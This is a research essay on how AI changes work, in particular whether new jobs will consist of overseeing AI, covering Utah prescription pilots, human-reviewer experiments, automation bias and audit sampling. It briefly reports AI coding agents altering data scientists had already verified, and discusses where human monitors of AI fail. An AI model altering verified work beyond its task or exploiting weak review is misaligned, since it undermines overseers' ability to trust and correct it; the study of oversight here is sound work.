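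The calculation assumes that machines do a task badly only when it is new, so it leaves out old tasks that they still do badly, such as much manual work. It also treats job titles as tasks and measures work by employment instead of value. Its least realistic assumption is that every task has the same lag.

Suppose instead that machines learn nine tenths of new tasks immediately and never take over the remaining tenth, perhaps because customers want a person to do them. If machines could do everything at the start, the share of work beyond them would slowly rise towards 10 percent. With new tasks appearing at 1.2 percent a year, it would reach 6 percent after 78 years. Creating new tasks faster would only make the share approach 10 percent sooner. When machines learn most new tasks almost immediately, the share of work left for people depends on what kinds of new tasks appear, and hardly at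 all on how many.

### Which dates new work postpones

The same rates give the share of work in each forecast year that would be new. The lower figure in each range is based on 0.5 percent a year and the higher one on 1.2 percent.

| Milestone | Year | Work that would be new by then | Does new work count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces the best AI researchers | 2027 | Up to 1% since 2026 | Only if AI research requires it |
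| AI does a stated share of cognitive work | 2030 | 3–7% since 2024 | Not in the share, but it affects jobs and incomes |
| Machines can do every task | 2047 | 12–25% since 2023 | Yes, if read literally |
| AI beats the professionals of 2025 | 2050 | 12–25% since 2025 | New occupations no, new tasks unclear |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2116 | 38–67% since 2023 | Yes, if read literally |

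New tasks leave the first two milestones almost unchanged, but they could postpone the 2050 date if panellists decided to count them. A system that could do all the work of 2025 and nothing newer would be unable to do an eighth to a quarter of the work of 2050, so it would fall short of the 90 percent that the institute requires. A system that learned new tasks within a few years would meet that threshold whether or not panellists counted them.

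The 2116 date is the hardest to interpret because as much as two thirds of work by then might be of kinds that did not exist when the researchers answered. They were therefore estimating when machines would master occupations that nobody could yet describe.

Definitions do not explain all the disagreement between forecasters, since Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data and the same definition. The forecasts also depend on each other. If AI can do AI research by 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, it could also do much of the work of teaching machines new tasks, and the lag for computer work might shrink to weeks. New work would then delay the broader milestones only slightly, except where machines needed new robots, or data that only people doing the job could supply. If the Forecasting Research Institute's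 experts are right about 2050, new work has more time to accumulate and the lag may stay at several years.

Even if the lag were very short for most work, people would keep any new tasks that machines were slow to take over. Anthropic's guide gives two examples of tasks a nurse might gain: checking how well an AI system decides which patients are most urgent, and reviewing a care plan that AI has proposed. How long nurses keep these tasks depends on when AI can reliably check its own work and when hospitals will let it.

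## Whether the new tasks are oversight: evidence from current workplaces

Anthropic's two examples of new tasks for nurses both involve checking an AI system. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that as machines take over more tasks, "an increasing percentage of human jobs and tasks" will concern the control of AI. If they are right, whether general AI is ever achieved depends largely on whether AI can learn to supervise itself.

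### What Narayanan and Kapoor predict

Narayanan and Kapoor use "control" broadly, to include auditing a system before its release and at intervals afterwards, and monitoring it while it runs so that people can step in when it departs from expected behaviour. People must also specify what the system should do, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to become a bigger part of many jobs. They point out that anyone who has outsourced software development knows how much of the effort goes into stating exactly what one wants.

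Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly by analogy with factories. Before the Industrial Revolution, most jobs consisted of manual labour. Today's factory workers monitor assembly lines, program robots, run quality checks and coordinate the response when equipment fails. Narayanan and Kapoor add that factory workers also still do tasks that need more thought or dexterity than machines have. Those tasks are left over from the old job, and a worker who does them is not controlling anything.

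Their other example consists almost entirely of old tasks that automation would leave to people. They quote Karen Levy, who has studied truck drivers, on what drivers do besides driving: they keep food at the right temperature, inspect and repair the truck, load and unload, deal with paperwork and talk to customers. Drivers may keep doing this work long after trucks drive themselves on motorways, but none of it is oversight of AI.

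Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to drive the change, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. This argument is convincing where the firm that uses the AI bears the losses from its errors. But the same essay describes industries, including meatpacking, mining and steamboats, in which firms left others to bear the harm from poor safety until regulators intervened. It also describes a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals were using it anyway, so firms can sell poorly controlled AI, at least for a time.

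Closer control of AI also does not have to require more people. Many of the methods that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend need little labour. For example, circuit breakers stop a system when it crosses a preset limit, language models judge whether proposed actions are safe, and simple, reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones. They see only a limited role for having a person approve every action, which is the most labour-intensive method. It removes most of the benefit of automation, so they expect that either the person will approve actions without properly checking them or a less safe competitor will win the business.

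### Software work as the leading case

Narayanan developed the prediction in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote to a machine-learning conference. He took software engineering as a leading indicator because programmers adopted AI agents early, and he divided the work into three layers. Engineers first decide what to build by finding out what customers need, planning and writing a specification. They then execute the plan by coding and debugging. Finally, they deliver the product, which means testing it, fitting it into customers' systems, maintaining it and understanding it well enough to be accountable for it. He estimates that execution was only about a third of the work even before AI. AI compresses that layer, and he argues that the other two are growing. He compares the engineer to a crane operator, who controls the machine while it does the lifting.

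The change in shares does not determine how many engineers a firm needs. Suppose a firm has 60 engineers, with 20 people's worth of time going to execution and 40 to deciding and delivering. If AI cuts execution time by 90 percent, 42 engineers can produce the same software. Deciding and delivering then take up 95 percent of their time instead of 67 percent, although the total time spent on them has not changed. The firm needs all of its other 18 engineers only if customers want 43 percent more software or if deciding and delivering take longer. If deciding and delivering took 50 percent longer, the firm would need 62 engineers.

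Narayanan expects demand to grow. He says successive programming tools each raised productivity nearly tenfold, while the number of software engineers grew by a factor of about 10,000. He and his colleagues also looked at layoffs that companies had blamed on AI, and in every case the company was under financial pressure.

Only some of the growing layers of work are oversight of AI. Engineers would have to meet customers and maintain old systems even if people still wrote every line of code. They also wrote specifications and tests long before language models existed. Most of what Narayanan describes is therefore old work that now takes up a larger share of the job.

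Evaluating AI agents is a better example of a new task. Narayanan, who leads a Princeton team that does this, says the work has become so specialised that evaluators are starting to form a separate community from the people who build agents. He thinks AI will take over tasks whose results are easy to verify, including much of the building, while people decide which properties a system should have.

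His team's measurements help explain why agents need so much checking. Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability means that an agent succeeds consistently, copes with small changes, judges accurately whether it has succeeded and does no lasting damage when it fails. Consistency has the most direct effect on the amount of human work. If an agent always fails on the same 30 percent of tasks, a firm can give it the other 70 percent without checking its work, but if the failures are random, someone has to check everything. The need for this kind of oversight could therefore fall quickly if agents became more consistent.

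### What scientists report

Some of the best survey evidence comes from scientists. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States and analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they spent on more research. They also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to physical experiments and validation.

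This finding combines two kinds of work. A biologist who grows cells to test a hypothesis is doing an experiment, as biologists did before AI, even if a language model suggested the hypothesis. A biologist who checks whether a model has summarised a paper correctly is overseeing AI. The growing backlog is evidence of demand for experiments. Hall also stresses, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that AI helps less in the laboratory. Codreanu said in an interview with Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery is still limited by "the types of tasks that AI may not yet be very good at".

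Scientists also report spending substantial time verifying AI output. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, looked for signs of this in more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. Within the same type of task, they did so more often when the request required more expertise. These figures are only a rough guide to oversight, because the chats don't record when a scientist reruns an analysis or opens a cited paper, and a scientist who asks for a revision may have changed their mind.

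Verification may also be replacing coding as the slowest part of scientific software projects, according to *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026). AI agents sometimes alter data that a scientist has already verified, so one check is not enough. For checks after every change, the paper recommends scripted tests over asking another AI agent.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that several scientists checked AI-generated code by running a small, easily inspected dataset through it to see whether the output was what they expected. Devising such checks seems to fall mostly to individual scientists. It is one of the clearest examples of a new task in these studies, but people may not do it for long, since the paper proposes that programming tools should generate the checks along with the code.

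Some tools already do part of the checking. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) reports an observational study of ten biologists who used Claude Science, an AI research agent, to analyze their own data on how cells and molecules are arranged in tissue. A second AI reviews each of the agent's analyses and flags possible errors. The study recorded whether the biologists consulted the reviewer's comments, the agent's explanations or the code. Where an AI reviewer does the first check, the person's task is to decide when to trust the reviewer.

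How much checking people must do depends partly on the field. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that in mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science, computers can do both the search for a result and the decisive check. In biology, the decisive check may be an experiment that takes months.

### Oversight by a few people

One recent mathematical project shows how little human checking may be needed when a computer can check the result. On October 26, 2026, Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the proof in 24 days as 43.1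 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Axiom's project website by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists four core contributors and 27 others. Divided among these 31 people, the code comes to about 1.4 million lines each. Reading one line a second for eight hours a day, each person would have needed 48 days to read their share, twice as long as the project lasted. The staff could not have checked the proof by reading it, and they did not need to because Lean checked it.

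People still had to set the goal and draw up the plan that the agents started from. The project also had to resolve 34 notable departures from the published proof, and Axiom is consulting some of the original experts about the list of errors. This is oversight in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, with more specification than inspection. But it took about 31 people less than a month, whereas the theorem had originally taken about 100 mathematicians decades to prove.

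Medicine has no equivalent of Lean, so human review matters more there, but it can still be temporary. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

| Stage | What physicians review | Reviews per prescription |
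|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 2 |
| Up to 500 patients | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 1 |
| After that | A physician reviews a monthly sample of 10 percent, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | About 0.1, plus those cases |

To move to the next stage, the company needs the state's written approval and must meet safety targets, including 95 percent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The adverse-event target is weaker than it sounds, because a system that seriously harmed six in every thousand patients would still have about a 5 percent chance of treating 500 without seriously harming any. Acne creams are unlikely to do that much damage, which is one reason the company gives for starting with them.

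The state's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and other parties (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), runs for 12 months and makes the company responsible for monitoring its own system. The state receives monthly reports. An earlier Utah pilot, in which AI renews existing prescriptions, has a similar design. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

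In these pilots, physicians supervise the AI system closely at first and less as its record improves, much as an employer does with a new recruit. This is a new task for physicians, but most of it is meant to disappear within months. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says he would like dermatologists to spend less time on basic acne and more on melanoma. On his account, physicians would move to more important existing work, and only a few would oversee the AI.

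### New work outside oversight

OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) gives a different account of why jobs survive. It sorts more than 900 American occupations by whether AI can do much of the work, whether a person is still necessary, and whether lower prices would bring in enough new customers to keep the workers busy.

| Near-term outlook | Share of jobs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
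| Higher risk of automation | 18% | AI can do much of the work, people are not essential and demand grows too little |
| Reorganisation | 24% | People remain essential, but each can do more and demand grows too little |
| Growth | 12% | Lower costs bring enough extra demand |
| Less immediate change | 46% | No single outcome is clearly most likely |

Richmond gives three reasons why a person may be necessary: the work is physical, it depends on trust or care, or the law requires a licensed person to approve a decision or take responsibility for it. Only the legal requirement is a form of oversight. For example, AI can do most of a court reporter's work, but in most American jurisdictions a person must certify each transcript. Plumbers keep their jobs because the work is physical, and primary school teachers keep theirs because the work depends on trust and care.

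Richmond's framework cannot show what share of jobs depends on oversight, because it counts each job under only one reason and puts physical reasons before legal ones. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, rated human necessity and demand. Richmond also says the categories are not forecasts. The reorganised jobs come closest to what Narayanan and Kapoor describe, since people stay for the tasks that only they can do, but Richmond expects there may be fewer of these jobs.

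Some jobs grow because demand rises. Suppose AI cuts both the labour needed to make a product and its price by 10 percent. If customers respond by buying 15 percent more, employment rises by 3.5 percent, because 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035. If they buy only 4 percent more, which is close to Richmond's estimates for teachers, employment falls by about 6 percent. The jobs that demand creates consist mostly of familiar work.

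Narayanan's own examples of occupations that survived AI fit this explanation better than they fit his prediction about control. Hinton predicted about a decade ago that radiologists would be almost extinct within five years, but their number has grown. Narayanan attributes this partly to greater demand for a task that has become faster and cheaper. He also says that the number of translators has remained roughly stable, although machine translation approached human quality nearly ten years ago. In 2025, however, he and Kapoor listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses, so the evidence on translators is unclear. Totals for an occupation can also hide changes within it. If employers kept their experienced staff to check AI's work and stopped hiring beginners, the total would fall only slowly.

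People are also using AI to do work that belongs to other occupations. In July 2026 OpenAI published an analysis of more than 800,000 work-related messages from American ChatGPT users in eight groups of occupations. About 61 percent concerned generic tasks such as writing emails. Of the rest, 43.5 percent concerned tasks from occupations other than the user's. Salespeople analysed customer data that they would once have sent to an analyst, and marketers repaired websites. Although these tasks are new to the workers, other people already did them, so a fixed list of tasks from 2025 would include them.

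The method could not have found tasks new to the economy, because it matched each message to an activity in the O*NET database. A message about managing a team of AI agents would be counted under the closest existing activity, such as troubleshooting software. But OpenAI's results suggest that oversight may spread to people who are poorly prepared to do it. A marketer who asks AI for a website script has to judge code that a programmer would once have written, and OpenAI says that such workers may need training to evaluate the AI's output.

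### How much oversight there is and how many people it needs

The evidence supports a modest version of the prediction. People who use AI heavily, especially programmers and scientists, are spending more time at work on checking and specifying. The evidence that oversight makes up most new work is much weaker. The largest changes in these studies are a growing demand for experiments, more work in existing occupations and the movement of tasks between occupations. Oversight is probably the most visible kind of new work, because the people who write about AI are often researchers and programmers who spend their days checking its output. None of these sources gives the number of people who oversee AI for a living.

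The number of people needed depends heavily on how much of the AI's work people check. On OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's version. The table applies the three review rules from the Utah pilot to these times, assuming AI does all such tasks and people only review the results. It shows how much output would have to increase to keep every professional as busy as before.

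| Review rule | Human time per task | Growth in output needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two people review everything | 218 minutes | 1.9 times |
| One person reviews everything | 109 minutes | 3.7 times |
| One person reviews a tenth | 11 minutes | 37 times |

The table leaves out the time people spend writing instructions and repairing bad work. With the less reliable models of 2025, repairs used up most of the time AI saved. But better models need fewer repairs, and employers who trust a system have reason to sample its work instead of reading everything. Customers might buy twice as many reports or legal contracts if they became cheap, but few markets would grow 37-fold. Oversight could therefore become a common task and still employ far fewer people than the work it replaced.

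Oversight also affects definitions of general AI differently from other new work. OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous" systems. If people must check an AI's output because it fails unpredictably, the system falls short of that requirement even on a fixed list of old tasks. Checking done only because the law requires a signature is not evidence that the AI lacks any ability. Pilots like Utah's can help distinguish these cases by showing whether errors increase when reviewers step back.

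## Experiments on whether people can oversee AI well

Experiments can test the people who review an AI system's work, whereas pilots like Utah's test the system itself. Researchers plant errors in the system's output, ask people to check it, and count the errors they catch and the correct answers they reject. If people do this well, oversight could remain valuable work for a long time, but if they do it badly, employers will pay for it mainly where the law or their customers require it.

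### What oversight requires

Oversight is meaningful when the overseer has the information, skill, time and authority to change outcomes for the better. A loan officer who never sees the applicant's file lacks information, and one who must approve 300 applications a day lacks time. Researchers can measure each condition separately:

| Condition | One way to measure it |
|---|---|
| Information | Show some reviewers more evidence than others and compare how many errors they catch |
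| Skill | Plant errors, then count both the errors that reviewers catch and the correct answers that they reject |
| Time | Compare the minutes that reviewers spend on a case with the minutes that a careful check takes |
| Authority | Count how often a reviewer's objection changes the decision, and find out what objecting costs the reviewer |

Most experiments measure skill. Authority is the hardest condition to reproduce, because a volunteer who rejects an AI's advice risks nothing at work.

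### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Engineers met these problems long before language models existed. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and aircraft cockpits, that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both tasks harder.

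Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator steadies a process with a few small corrections, but one who has only watched it for months may overcorrect and make it swing back and forth. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour early to get a feel for this, while someone answering an alarm has to act on very little information. An alarm usually means that something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than normal running requires.

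Experiments from around 1950 showed that even highly motivated people cannot monitor a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic difficulty is that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", because if the computer weighs more factors than the operator, and does so faster, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

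A lawyer reviewing an AI-drafted contract has an easier job than a pilot whose autopilot has just disconnected, because the lawyer has time to think. Bainbridge herself thought that people without time pressure could be "impressive problem solvers". Most experiments with modern AI give reviewers minutes rather than seconds, so they test whether her pessimism holds under better conditions.

### Whether people and AI do better together

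*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever was better alone. According to MIT Sloan, where Malone works, combinations were most promising for creating content and for tasks where people outperformed the AI. Outperforming the AI becomes harder as it improves.

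Medical trials show the same pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians up to six written cases and let half of them use a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the model scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a later trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI helped physicians whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but neither arrangement clearly beat the AI alone.

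*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) shows how the loss arises. In its experiment, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer and cited sources of an AI assistant called CORA, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

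The counts that Chanda and colleagues publish also imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, so a physician who always accepted its answer would have scored 87.5 percent. Physicians did much better with CORA's help than before, but their final answers were still worse than CORA's. CORA ran on an open-weight model here, Llama 4 Scout. On a separate set of questions without physicians, it did better with GPT-5 than with a Llama 4 model, so the gap between CORA and the physicians would probably be wider today.

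### Errors that reviewers miss

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. About 70 percent of the physicians consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician. Those who received flawed suggestions scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9 percent. Only half of the first group's cases contained planted errors, so the gap on those cases was probably about twice as large.

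Experience only partly protects reviewers against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
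|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that monitored only normal cases would not have discovered which radiologists were good at oversight.

Programmers have an advantage over radiologists because they can run the code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes defective in a way that the available checks didn't catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. Participants kept busy throughout, so counting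 clicks or approvals would not have shown whether anyone had examined the code. In earlier interviews, one AI user said that a fabricated citation had "snapped me out of it", a warning that silent defects don't provide.

Confidence is a poor guide to skill here too. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well 86 Python programmers could judge assertions, which are statements of what must be true of a program's result that a computer can check automatically. The programmers correctly judged 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, no better than chance. They rated their confidence at about four out of five in both cases.

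In hiring, important errors often become visible only across many decisions. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose three of five applicants for an interview. The résumés were of similar quality, and names and memberships signalled each applicant's race. Without AI, or with even-handed AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured the same group up to 90 percent of the time. Some followed the AI even though they considered its advice poor. Participants had four minutes for each set of five résumés, so lack of time may explain part of the result.

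### Correct answers that reviewers reject

Reviewers also reject good work. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for a security flaw. After each choice, they told participants that a person had written one fix and AI the other, though AI had written both. Most participants ignored the labels, but some switched to the fix labeled as human, and a few admitted that the label was their reason.

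A larger experiment found both kinds of mistake in the same people. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen applicant had done well in an earlier task. Some worked without AI, some with an AI that took gender and nationality into account, and some with one that ignored both.

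Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. When it clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, and they earned no more than people without AI. Participants without AI favoured women, while those who used the AI that took gender into account favoured men, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Oversight by these professionals therefore lost most of the benefit of the AI's accuracy without preventing its discrimination.

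### When reviewing adds more errors than it removes

Whether a reviewer improves results depends on both kinds of mistake and on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer catches and fixes half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 5 percent of its correct answers. The table shows what happens to 100 cases:

| AI's error rate | Errors before review | Errors fixed | New errors | Errors after review |
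|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 15 | 3.5 | 18.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.5 | about 5 | about 5.5 |

The same reviewer, with the same skill, removes more than a third of the errors of a poor system and multiplies those of a very good one by more than five. In general, if the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors and overrides a share *w* of its correct answers, then review helps only if

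*e* > *w* / (*c* + *w*).

For the invented reviewer, the break-even error rate is 0.05/0.55, or about 9 percent. The same formula works for real reviewers. CORA gave 92 wrong answers, and the physicians' final answer was right in 31 of those cases. It gave 644 correct answers, and the physicians' final answer was wrong in 67 of those cases.

| Reviewers | Share of errors caught | Share of correct answers rejected | Break-even error rate |
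|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reviewer | 50% | 5% | 9% |
| Physicians using CORA | 34% | 10% | 24% |
| Programmers judging assertions | 49% | 26% | 35% |

CORA's error rate was 12.5 percent, well below the physicians' break-even rate, so accepting all its answers would have been better than relying on their judgement. A team of programmers as good as those Kaufman and Murali tested should accept an AI's assertions without checking them unless more than about a third are wrong.

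The formula counts all errors equally, but they are rarely equally bad. If missing an AI's error is 20 times as bad as wrongly overriding it, because the first leads to a missed cancer and the second to an unnecessary scan, then the hypothetical reviewer's break-even rate falls from 9 percent to about 0.5 percent. Review can therefore be worthwhile even for a very accurate system if reviewers tend to make the less harmful kind of error.

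The formula also assumes that reviewers behave the same way at every error rate, which they probably don't. Researchers planted errors in half of the cases that one group of Pakistani physicians saw, and in 30 percent of the later mammograms. Reviewers who met an error only once in 200 cases would expect fewer errors, and by Bainbridge's reasoning they would catch a smaller share. They might also override the AI less often. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or about 2 percent. Pathologists became less accurate with its help in only 32 observations, and improvements were more common. Even pathologists who accepted every answer would have made few mistakes, because the AI was so rarely wrong.

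### What makes reviewers better

Giving reviewers more information does not reliably help them tell when an AI's advice is wrong. When the physicians thought a source supported CORA's answer, they were more likely to give up their own, whether or not CORA was right. If they had been wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 77 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent when no source seemed to support it. If they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support CORA's.

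Explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Kaufman and Murali found no overall benefit from plain-English comments explaining the assertions. Programmers were more confident when a comment described an assertion inaccurately than when there was no comment.

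Help from another AI doesn't necessarily save the reviewer time either. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in 12 short programs and asked 29 developers to review some of them. Developers who started from a ChatGPT review concentrated on the places it mentioned, and found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones. Other reviews started from a list of every planted problem, to simulate a perfect AI reviewer. These still took as long as reviews done without help, because the developers had to verify each comment.

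Three other approaches look more promising:

- **Making failures visible.** The programmers in Dissanayake's experiment were good at dealing with errors that a test had exposed. Bainbridge gave designers similar advice in 1983, that automatic systems should fail obviously.
- **Giving feedback.** The lenders and recruiters told Gaudeul and colleagues that they could not judge when to override the AI because they never learned how their decisions turned out. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and biases.
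- **Combining independent opinions.** The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI, because the two make different errors, which partly cancel out.

The Max Planck result matters most for the future of human work, because it shows that someone can add value without being as good as the AI. A second opinion helps if its errors differ from the first's and it gets no more weight than it deserves. In the usual review arrangement, the person sees the AI's answer, which makes their opinion less independent, and then has the final say, which gives their opinion all the weight. Even with a better arrangement, the benefit would shrink as the AI made fewer errors.

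### Losing the skill to oversee

If experience protects reviewers, anything that reduces it will make oversight worse. The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out suspicious growths. They compared examinations done without AI before and after the system's introduction. The share in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent within months.

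The Polish comparison, published in 2025, was not randomized, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. But the fall is what Bainbridge would predict. Programmers notice something similar. One told Dissanayake and colleagues in an interview that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI wrote everything.

Bainbridge expected the loss to be worse for the next generation. The operators of the first automated plants had learned by running plants by hand. Their successors would have to learn in a classroom, and people forget most of what they learn there if they never use it. The same could happen to auditors or lawyers if AI does the routine work on which beginners now learn. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. A hospital could ask doctors to read some scans without AI. Employers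 would have to keep paying for this practice even though the AI rarely fails. Bainbridge considered it the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

### What is left when the AI is better than its reviewer

A reviewer who makes an AI's answers worse should stop checking them one by one. Other kinds of oversight do not require the reviewer to be better at the task than the AI.

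Part of overseeing AI is deciding what the system should do. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that much of their oversight of AI agents happened before the agent started, when they set limits and planned the work with it. This relies on knowledge that the AI may lack. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI reviewer found every textbook bug that the researchers had planted. Other bugs broke only the conventions of an industry. For example, one program called for aircraft maintenance only when both flight hours and flight cycles had passed their limits, although either should have been enough. AI reviewers caught these bugs between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was. Someone has to write the rule down, but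 the AI can then apply it to every later program. People could therefore run out of work supplying this kind of expertise, but not work that comes from their authority to choose between goals.

Sample audits also work with imperfect reviewers. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen cases can be about 95 percent confident that the AI's error rate is below 1 percent. An auditor who notices only half of the errors needs to find none in about 600 cases for the same confidence, which is 0.6 percent of the work if the system handles 100,000 cases. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time, an auditor who wrongly objects to 5 percent of its correct answers will raise about five false alarms for every real error in the sample. Disputed cases therefore need a slower and more reliable check, such as a biopsy, which is practical because so few cases are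 disputed. Employers could also plant errors to measure how many their auditors catch, though Bainbridge warned that artificially frequent failures would teach operators to distrust the system.

Where a computer can check the result, as Lean did in Axiom's mathematical project, people don't need to read the work. They still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, and the programmers' trouble with assertions suggests that this is difficult. Kaufman and Murali give the example of a program that should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. An AI wrote an assertion for it that looks right but ignores pairs of equal numbers, which are as close as two numbers can be. A computer checking the program against this assertion would enforce the mistake. Still, reading one line is much less work than reading a million, and several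 experts can read it independently.

### Responsibility without control

Someone also has to be legally responsible for the result, and that person doesn't have to be better than the machine. As long as the law requires a human signature, the cost of computing power does not limit the signer's wage as it does for other work in Restrepo's model. But the law can also make a company responsible, as Utah did with Nolla Health, and then nobody has to sign each decision.

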